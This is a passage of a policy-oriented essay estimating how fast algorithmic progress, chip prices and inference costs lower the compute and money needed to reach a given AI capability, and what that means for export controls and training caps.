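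A good reply to the objection about starting points, which the commenter anticipated, is that followers really do start there. If a wasteful run is the first to show that a capability is possible, people will naturally use its compute to estimate what the capability requires, though others may soon manage with far less. A government that bases its expectations on the first run will be surprised by how quickly the second and third appear. But developers can remove a given piece of waste only once, so a steep fall in the first few months after an inefficient model, though real, is a bad basis for predicting the next three years.

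Later models may also look better than they are because developers tune them to popular tests or because test questions leak into the training data. Even allowing for this, the commenter agreed that 3-fold was too low for catching up. Both then forecast the smallest training run that would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a year after its September 2025 release. They disagreed much less about this forecast than about the method. The contributor's forecast implied a 20-fold reduction in compute, and the commenter's about 13-fold.

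### What the choice of rate means over three years

Suppose a capability takes 10^25 FLOP to train today. At 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, renting H100s for the run costs about $14 million. The table keeps the chips and prices the same, so every change comes from algorithmic efficiency. The last column gives the time until one server with eight H100s could do the run in a month.

| Yearly saving | Compute after three years (FLOP) | Rent after three years | Years until one server is enough |
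|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^23 | about $510,000 | 6.5 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^22 | about $64,000 | 4.0 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^22 | about $14,000 | 3.1 |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^19 | about $64 | 1.7 |

If the compute required falls 3-fold a year, a follower in the third year needs about 360 chips for a month, enough that a cloud company could notice and ask questions. At 6-fold a year, the run needs about 45 chips for a month, which would not look unusual at a small company or a university. At 60-fold, one chip finishes the run in a day and a half, and no policy that works by limiting compute could prevent it.

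The last row is very unlikely to come true. It requires a 216,000-fold saving, far larger than anything in the data, and would mean that a training run nearly 7,000 times smaller than GPT-3's could achieve the capability. For followers who can study and use the leaders' models, a rate of around 10-fold is better supported, because it is close to the longer series in the LessWrong data and to the alternative estimates in *Rosetta Stone*. A developer without access to other people's models and recent methods would progress more slowly, perhaps at a rate nearer to 3-fold.

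An export control or training cap that keeps a dangerous capability scarce until one server is enough would do so for more than six years if the compute required falls 3-fold a year, but for about three years if it falls 10-fold. Cheaper chips would shorten both periods. If the government learns of the capability a year after it first appears, about two years are left at the higher rate.

### The loss curves of November and December 2026

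These estimates use models from 2025 and earlier. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a record of their own pretraining loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He wanted developers to have a common measure to base shared safety standards on.

OpenAI's measure is log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a pretrained model gives to each correct next token in text it has not seen. A lower number means better prediction. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 gave the correct token a typical probability of 40%, and the later model 47%.

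METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the figures OpenAI published for 13 models, leaving out an unreleased internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate but takes less than a year at the new one. The faster rate is based on only about nine months of data.

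Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though GPT-5.2 was far more capable. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the more recent fall in loss as evidence that pretraining still has room to improve.

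OpenAI's loss shows a break in trend that capability indices do not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested on 5 December that this mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Many benchmarks let a model think at length, but a loss measurement does not. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ in capability, and a large fall in loss need not produce an equally large jump in scores. METR presented this as a hypothesis in a research note that had received less review than its usual reports.

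The LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks METR should have considered a more mundane explanation for the acceleration (*gw's Shortform*). On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and took advantage of compute it had previously been unable to use. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had similarly described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. If gw's explanation is right, the acceleration is a delayed, one-time jump, and the rate should drop once OpenAI has caught up.

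The measurement may also have distorted the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so such a change could hide an improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that the test set, which comes from its own code, is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the pattern.

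The reason the loss fell matters most to followers, but it can't be determined from the curve, which gives no compute figures. If OpenAI found better methods, the compute needed for older capabilities falls as those methods spread, but if it mainly ran larger training jobs, the frontier advanced and the compute needed for a fixed capability stayed the same. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models stayed below 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that progress came from better methods, at least at that company.

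Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve on 4 December, and it goes back to Claude 1. Each company tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their values. 机器之心 reports a large fall in loss for Anthropic's unreleased November 2026 model and a clear rise in capability over Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

### Why capability can rise while the loss stays still

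Developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins, so the later training cannot change it. Reinforcement learning also rewards correct results rather than accurate prediction of existing text. If a pretrained model solves a certain kind of problem once in twenty attempts, reinforcement learning can make the successful approach its usual one. It can also teach the model to check its work and start again after a mistake. These changes make the model much more useful.

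Kaplan's figures show how much capability can differ between models with nearly the same loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives losses of about 0.904 for GPT-4o and o1 and 0.902 for o3, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index were 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them, 0.876, but scored only 137. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

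Open-weight models allow a broader check, because anyone can measure their loss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast reasoning models' capability rises when the underlying pretrained model's loss is held fixed. Capability at fixed loss rose 52% as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%, and the choice of test text made little difference. An efficiency estimate based on loss alone, like the 8.4-month halving time, would therefore miss around half of recent progress among these models. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading closed models.

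### What the regressions cannot separate

All these studies compare finished models, which differ in several ways at once. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues cannot distinguish better methods from better data, since both reduce the training needed to reach a given loss. The difference matters to a follower, who can read about a method in a paper but has to obtain or build a good dataset. Data may account for more of the saving. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) attributes a 12-fold saving between 2019 and 2025 to data and a 3.7-fold saving to changes in the models, as measured in small training runs.

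Reasoning models also make the causes of progress hard to separate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that heavier reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning and more inference compute all arrived within a few months of each other. An index built from one benchmark, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The new training may have helped less there because the benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

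Companies also adopted the new training at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that was still running in late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that the slope of OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same boost from reinforcement learning. A regression on the best models of each date would not separate the invention of a method from its adoption by a second company.

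The effect of distillation is even harder to isolate because developers often don't disclose it. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues leaves out models known to be distilled because the final run accounts for only part of the compute behind them. The LessWrong contributor kept them in because a real follower will use whatever stronger models are available. Keeping them is better for estimating how soon a capability spreads, but the resulting rate applies only to followers who can query or download a stronger model.

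The effect of new methods is also hard to separate from the effect of scale, because developers introduced new methods while they were building larger models. The data therefore contain few small runs with the newest methods and few large runs with the oldest. In the main estimates of both studies, Ho and colleagues assume that a year's progress saves the same proportion of compute at every size. Some innovations save proportionally more in larger runs. To the extent that these innovations account for most of the progress, a follower training at 10^21 FLOP will gain less each year than the published averages.

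## Experiments that retrain models with old and new methods

Retraining experiments let researchers separate causes of progress that they can't separate by comparing finished models. They train a model, change one part of the training recipe, train again on the same data and compare how much compute each version needs to reach the same loss. An experiment that removes part of a modern recipe to see what it contributed is called an ablation. Researchers can also repeat the comparison at several sizes to test the assumption that a year's progress saves the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones.

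For language models up to 2023, that assumption looks wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looks for the individual innovations behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated from regressions. In small models, it could account for less than a hundredth of that gain.

### Taking a modern model apart

Their ablations used a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. They retuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) for each change and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

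| Part of the recipe | Older method | Newer method | Compute saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | after each layer | before each layer | 1.87-fold |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters | stochastic gradient descent | AdamW | 1.67-fold |
| Position encoding, which marks each token's place in the text | sinusoidal | rotary | 1.44-fold |
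| Activation function, the nonlinear step in each layer | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17-fold |
| Learning-rate schedule | inverse square root | cosine or linear | under 1.05-fold |

These savings don't multiply. When the researchers reverted four components at once, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, rather than the 3.55-fold predicted from the individual results. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't fit it. Swapping parts one at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed.

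Replacing the whole modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading design before 2017, raised the compute requirement 7.9-fold at this size. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for mixtures of experts (2-fold), better data (3-fold) and better tokenizers (1.6-fold), which they had not tested. The four factors multiply to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Two changes that save more in larger runs

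An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. A transformer compares all the tokens in a passage with one another at once, through a mechanism called attention. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs, and fitted the same type of curve to each:

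L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C the training compute and 1.9 the part of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. At these values, halving the removable loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a transformer and about 31,000 times with an LSTM. The transformer's compute advantage therefore grows as the target loss falls, from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at 4.4, and the curves imply about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. An early-style transformer without the later refinements had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, so those refinements save roughly the same proportion of compute at every scale.

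The other change that saves more at scale is the rebalancing of model size and data. OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text, whereas the Chinchilla rule increases both equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of this switch from the published formulas instead of training models. By their equation, it saves about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and 7-fold at 10^23. (The calculation assumes that developers had really been following the 2020 advice, which is unclear for many models.)

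At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level the researchers use for 2023, moving from LSTMs to transformers cuts the compute needed 352-fold, the rebalancing cuts it 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. Because these savings multiply, the researchers calculate each change's share on a logarithmic scale. The first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total on that measure.

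The ranking is much more certain than the total. By the factor-of-six rule, the largest transformer in these experiments took around 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates to 65,000 times as much compute. With the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total falls to 485-fold if the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller and rises to 35,860-fold if it is 25% larger. Scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress in either case. LSTMs might also scale better if anyone tuned them as carefully as transformers.

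Data is the largest untested ingredient. Patel and Han credit it with most of the saving since 2019, but Gundlach doubts that it mattered so much. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, he suggests that better text contributed perhaps a 2-fold to 4-fold saving since GPT-2, and that developers gained more by learning how much text to use and repeating it less often.

If most of the gain depends on scale, steady yearly progress can appear even when nobody invents anything. Developers kept raising their compute budgets, and each increase widened the transformer's lead over the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers, all built by the same method. Their efficiency rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't rise at all relative to ordinary transformers. In a regression that starts in 2012, some of the growth in budgets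 will therefore appear as progress in methods.

### Methods that help small runs

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted well-known innovations by whether they help at every scale of compute ("compute-independent") or mainly at large scales ("compute-dependent"). From published results, they estimated compute savings of 20-fold to 50-fold for the transformer and 7-fold to 11-fold for mixtures of experts, both compute-dependent. The compute-independent methods saved much less, with estimates of 1.7-fold for rotary position encoding and 1.67-fold for layer normalisation.

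They then trained small versions, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The table gives each method's compute saving relative to a plain version of the same model. A number below 1 means the method needed more compute than the plain version.

| Method | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
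| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run attention on the chip | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Those three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention, which shares memory between parts of the attention mechanism | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the others | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The two compute-dependent methods improved with size, as Sanderson and colleagues expected. But the three supposedly compute-independent methods lost about half their combined benefit when the model roughly doubled in size, which suggests they are better suited to small runs. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and each run stopped at 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of a full training run. The saving reported for sparse attention at the larger size is also doubtful. By the researchers' definition it should be above 1, because the model with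 sparse attention reached a lower loss than the plain one in the same number of steps.

The savings from mixtures of experts are a more important uncertainty. Gundlach and colleagues assigned them a constant 2-fold saving. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, cites two later studies that found savings of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20, both growing with compute. Either result would raise the scale-dependent share above 88%. Forethought also thinks reinforcement learning is probably scale-dependent, since a model has to succeed occasionally before training can reinforce its successes. The benefit of data filtering may instead shrink with compute, because one study found that filtering helps small runs and eventually harms large ones.

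### The GPT-2 speed records

Since 2024, volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun have competed to train a GPT-2-class model as fast as possible on one server with eight H100 chips. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV* contains a copy of the contest's documentation. Models may have at most 124 million active parameters and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a collection of web text that entrants may not change.

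| Date | Record time |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| November 2024 | 7.2 minutes |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes |
| Autumn 2025 | about 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds |
| June 2026 | 77 seconds |

The record time for the NanoGPT speedrun fell 35-fold in about two years. The times for 2025 come from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. An automated research project by the developer Recursive set the June record (Wang, 2026).

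That is far faster than any long-run estimate for small models, mainly because the contestants started with an old recipe and could use existing techniques to improve it. METR (2026) classified the first 77 records, which together gave a 31-fold speed-up. Techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries contributed 6.7-fold, adaptations of existing work 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6-fold. Gundlach therefore averages the gain over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives about 1.6-fold a year. He found almost the same rate in his experiments with runs of 10^18 FLOP.

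The full GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, has also become cheap to train. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), says the original run took 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips and cost about $43,000. By January 2026 he could match its test scores in 3.04 hours on eight H100s for about $73. programmerraja's *Nanochat* lists a later run that took 1.65 hours and cost $48. Karpathy's figures imply a 600-fold fall in cost. Cheaper computing operations account for about 11-fold of that, and methods, data and better use of the chips account for the remaining 50-fold or so, about 1.8-fold a year.

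Keller Jordan, the speedrun's founder, concedes that some of its methods work only at small sizes. In October 2024 the record recipe was almost four times as fast as the original at 124 million parameters. At 1.5 billion, it was 2.5 times cheaper than Karpathy's baseline on a different measure. Other methods have worked in much larger models. Muon, an optimiser from the third record, was later used to train GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two very large Chinese open-weight models.

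### What a small developer gains

The same eleven years of research produced very different savings at different scales, according to Gundlach's estimates:

| Size of the training run (FLOP) | Efficiency gain, 2012–2023 | Average yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | about 20-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 10^18 | about 155-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | about 3,360-fold | 2.1-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have helped large developers more than small ones. For someone with a small fixed budget, better algorithms helped about as much as better chips over this period, or less.

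Smaller developers may still reach a capability that once took a large training run, because the saving from a new method depends on the level of performance, regardless of who trains the model. If a leading developer uses 10^25 FLOP to train a model and a new method later reaches the same performance with 10^24, anyone who has 10^24 FLOP available gets the full tenfold saving.

Scale-dependence matters more as the required run shrinks, because later methods have to work at the smaller size. A method that saves tenfold in a run of 10^25 FLOP would save almost nothing in a run of 10^22 FLOP if its advantage changed with scale as the transformer's did. The compute needed for a fixed capability should therefore fall quickly at first and more slowly as it approaches 10^22 FLOP, roughly what one eight-chip server can do in a month. A follower who trains from scratch would probably have to wait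 longer than the three years that a steady tenfold yearly saving implies.

Methods designed for small runs could make up some of the difference. The speedrun shows that people can find many such methods if they try, and most large companies have had little reason to look for them. But the speedrun's gains come from runs of 10^19 FLOP or less, and nobody has shown that similar methods could reduce the compute needed for a capability from 10^25 FLOP to 10^22. These methods are more useful to someone who needs a good small model for a narrow purpose.

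In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that scale-dependence hardly affects the efficiency gains that AI companies measure internally. He is interested in whether AI systems could improve algorithms explosively without additional chips. He imagines a company that trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the new model with the old methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports a gain of about 3-fold. If it had tested the new methods at the 2025 scale, it would have found a 2.5-fold gain. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is sound, because a company that compares its methods every year or so includes only a little growth in compute, whereas a comparison with the LSTMs of 2012 includes all the growth since then.

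Davidson's argument applies to a developer that stays near the frontier. A follower with a third of the leader's compute would get nearly the same benefit from each new method, but one with a thousandth might not, and a company's internal figures wouldn't show the difference. His conclusion also depends on a guess about how companies measure this benefit, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

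### The compute needed to discover a method

Restricting compute could also slow the discovery of new methods, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations behind two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used in all the original paper's experiments. The transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight P100 chips. At 40% utilisation, a single H100 could repeat them in a little over a day.

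Barnett found that a limit equal to GPT-2's training compute, or to the speed of eight H100s, would still have allowed about half of the innovations. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for testing, such as ZeRO, which spreads training across many chips. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

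His count includes only successful experiments from the first paper on each method, so it leaves out failures and later tests at scale. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully.

The count also gives every innovation equal weight, although Gundlach's results suggest that the transformer and the rebalancing of model size and data mattered far more than the rest. A tight limit would have affected the two differently. The transformer was already clearly better in small experiments, but rebalancing has only about a 1.2-fold advantage at 10^20 FLOP, so researchers confined to runs of that size would have had little reason to notice it.

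In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), who worked on the Sanderson study, expects hardware restrictions to delay the major scale-dependent discoveries in particular. Davidson had objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use hundreds of H100s, far more than an independent researcher has. Barnett found that, among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount needed grew 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, the median requirement for such innovations will be around 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and a limit well below that would constrain research more than it would have in the past.

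AI agents could make the search cheaper, though so far they save researchers' time more than compute. The AI company Prime Intellect tested agents on the speedrun and found that they were good at tuning and combining known methods but needed new human records to keep improving. METR (2026) started several agents from the March 2026 record. After more than $10,000 of spending, the best of them, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, had achieved no more than people would for about $3,000. Stronger models have come out since. In most of the agents' runs, experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost, even though each training run lasted less than two minutes. METR thinks a better setup would waste less, but if agents make research labour cheap, developers with plenty of chips for experiments will benefit most.

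## Prices: rented chips, cheaper inference and pooled hardware

A developer who needs a thousand Nvidia H100s for a month can rent them, which cost about $2 million in October 2026. Buying them would cost about $26 million, based on Epoch AI's figure of about $26,000 per H100 in 2025, and the developer would also have to pay for servers, a building and a grid connection.

Renting a chip costs more than buying it after about 13 months of continuous use. Renting therefore saves little money for a leading developer, whose chips are rarely idle, but a lot for someone who wants to do a single training run.

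### What an hour of chip time has cost

Amazon began renting out Nvidia's K80 chips in September 2016 at $0.90 an hour. The table gives Amazon's on-demand list prices for the leading chips of the next seven years, and a price from October 2026 based on actual rentals from smaller, specialised cloud companies. The last column is the rent for a fixed run of 10^24 FLOP, about three times GPT-3's training compute, if the chips average 40% of their top speed.

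| Date | Chip | Price per chip-hour | Top speed (FLOP per second) | Rent for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | K80 (half a card) | $0.90 | 4.4 × 10^12 | $142 million |
| October 2017 | V100 | $3.06 | 1.25 × 10^14 | $17 million |
| November 2020 | A100 | $4.10 | 3.1 × 10^14 | $9 million |
| July 2023 | H100 | $12.29 | 10^15 | $8.5 million |
| October 2026 | H100 | $2.74 | 10^15 | $1.9 million |

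For 2016 the arithmetic is:

4.4 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP per chip-hour

10^24 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 158 million chip-hours

158 million × $0.90 ≈ $142 million

And for 2026:

10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour

10^24 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 694,000 chip-hours

694,000 × $2.74 ≈ $1.9 million

The cost of renting chips for the run fell 75-fold in ten years, or about 1.5-fold a year. The 2016 figure is hypothetical, since the run would have occupied 18,000 K80s for a year, whereas 1,000 H100s can finish it in 29 days.

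Most of the drop between 2016 and 2017 came from a change in the chips. The V100 has special circuits for multiplying matrices of 16-bit numbers, a precision that neural networks tolerate well, while the K80's figure is for 32-bit arithmetic. The rent per unit of computation hardly changed from 2020 to 2023, because the H100 is three times as fast as the A100 but Amazon charged three times as much for it.

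Demand for H100s far exceeded supply in 2023. The entrepreneur Eugene Cheah wrote in October 2024 that renters had paid as much as $8 an hour for one the year before, and that several marketplaces now offered them for under $2.

Prices rose again in 2026. The four-year-old H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up from $2.69 a month earlier, according to figures from the compute exchange Ornn in 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips had turned to the H100. Scott (2026) reported in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that Nebius, a cloud company, raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October.

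These prices vary with how they are measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the $2.74 transaction price used above, but also a median advertised price of $3.53 in the same week. Prices can also reverse quickly. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply.

Ornn's September price for the B200, a Blackwell chip, was $6.75 an hour, about twice the price of an H100. The B200 does a little over twice as much arithmetic, so a training run costs nearly the same on either. The H200 cost $4.56, 39% more than the H100, though the two have the same top speed for arithmetic. Renters were paying for the H200's larger and faster memory, which matters most for running large models, so someone who only wants cheap training has little reason to rent one.

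The 10^26 FLOP run that would cost $140 million at $2 an hour costs about $190 million at October's price. This 37% increase delays a follower only briefly. If better methods cut the compute needed for a capability 10-fold a year, they offset the increase in about seven weeks, or in three and a half months if the cut is 3-fold a year.

### What a dollar of hardware buys

Rental prices depend on scarcity as well as technology, so purchase prices are a steadier measure of chip progress. Epoch AI reports that performance per dollar improved 49% a year for chips sold from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

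Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold over nine years, or about 49% a year. Epoch AI measures performance by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so that the switch to smaller number formats doesn't count as progress. An earlier Epoch study of graphics chips found that 16-bit performance per dollar doubled every 2.3 years, which means it grew about 35% a year.

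By any of these figures, better methods and data lower the cost of a capability much more than hardware does. Chips that improve 49% a year take nearly six years to cut a cost tenfold.

### The price of using a model

Most people who use an advanced model never train one. They pay a company by the token to run it for them. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how quickly this gets cheaper at a fixed level of performance. They recovered old token prices from archived web pages for April 2024 to October 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used on a benchmark. A model with cheap tokens but very long answers therefore counts as expensive. They then fitted this equation separately for each benchmark:

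log(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here t is time in years, and the logit stretches out differences between scores near 0% and 100%, where the same gain is harder to get than in the middle. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price for models with the same score. The main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

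Prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and on a set of competition mathematics problems. The estimate for a software-repair benchmark was similar, but it rests on 19 models and is also consistent with no fall.

Competition between sellers could explain part of the price decline. To remove that effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any cloud company can host, so nobody can charge much more than the chips cost. After adjusting for falling hardware prices, they attribute about a 3-fold price decline per year to better algorithms.

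Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate is higher. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That price fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The annual decline was 16- to 19-fold in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games.

Their most striking example is the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, which fell from about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model in January 2025 to 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna under 18 months later. That is a fall of about 80-fold a year, but it is measured from when the score had only just become achievable, which is when prices fall fastest. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to offer a capability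 can briefly charge a premium for it.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) finds a far slower decline across 21,024 posted prices. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the list price per token at a fixed level of capability fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), and it didn't fall in 2026.

Zhu's index covers the whole market, whereas Epoch tracks the cheapest option. This explains only part of the gap, because even the lowest price per token above a fixed capability level fell 37% to 57% a year in Zhu's data. The rest is probably because Epoch's measure includes savings from shorter answers and lower reasoning settings, which a price per token misses. Zhu also tried to estimate a price per completed task and could not establish a decline. But his token counts come from a single measurement in summer 2026 and cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, so they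 are too limited to refute the 13-fold figure.

The price of the cheapest route is the better measure of who can afford a capability, because a buyer with little money will look for that route. But one reader of Roodman and Bye objected that benchmark questions have clear answers, while a real project also needs retries, checking and human time. Another reader, Nils Lehr, pointed out that AI companies run at a loss, so investors may be paying for some of the decline in prices.

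None of these rates applies to training. A model with a low price per answer may even have been very expensive to train, as with small models trained on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

### Why the total bill can still rise

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running their benchmarks stayed flat or rose, even though reaching a given level of performance became much cheaper. Newer models were larger and reasoned for longer, and developers used the savings to reach higher scores. Testing some models on the software-repair benchmark cost thousands of dollars.

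Usage has grown too. Martindale (2026) reports in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* that mid-tier models offer 90% of a flagship's capability at a sixth of the cost. If every user switched to them while token volume rose 25-fold, the total bill would still quadruple.

Much of the new demand comes from agents, which work through long tasks on their own. One user can run several at once. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly two billion on the number of agents that could soon run on cheap models.

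The size of an operation therefore still depends on money and chips. Suppose a thousand agents searching for software flaws cost $100,000 a day. If prices fell at Epoch's rate for a year, the same search would cost about $7,700 a day, which a small criminal group might be able to afford. A government that kept spending $100,000 a day could then run 13,000 such agents.

### Training over ordinary internet links

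Renting chips from a cloud company leaves a customer record. Pooling hardware from many owners could leave no single record of a large run, but the machines have to exchange enormous amounts of data.

In the standard method, every machine holds a copy of the model and processes different text. After each step, the machines average their proposed corrections to the parameters so the copies stay identical. For a model with 10 billion parameters, one set of corrections at 32 bits each is 40 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes more than five minutes, while the computing for a step may take 20 seconds, so the chips would be idle almost all the time.

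Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, from 2023, lets the copies drift apart for a while. Each machine takes H steps on its own, and only then do the machines compare results:

Δ = θ_old − average of θ₁, θ₂, …, θ_k

Here θ_old is the shared parameters at the start of the round, and θ₁ to θ_k are the versions that the k machines have reached. A second optimiser applies Δ as if it were an ordinary correction, with some momentum from earlier rounds, and sends out the new shared parameters. With eight workers and H set to 500, the DeepMind researchers matched the quality of standard training while communicating 500 times less.

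Prime Intellect used this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on one trillion tokens. Thirty independent providers contributed hardware on three continents, and up to 14 eight-chip servers worked at once. The machines synchronised every 100 steps and compressed each number they sent from 32 bits to 8, which together cut the traffic 400-fold. On the one-gigabit connection above, an exchange would take about 80 seconds in every 35 minutes.

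The largest pooled training run with published details by early 2026 produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval, and the network's software checked each contribution.

| Run | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
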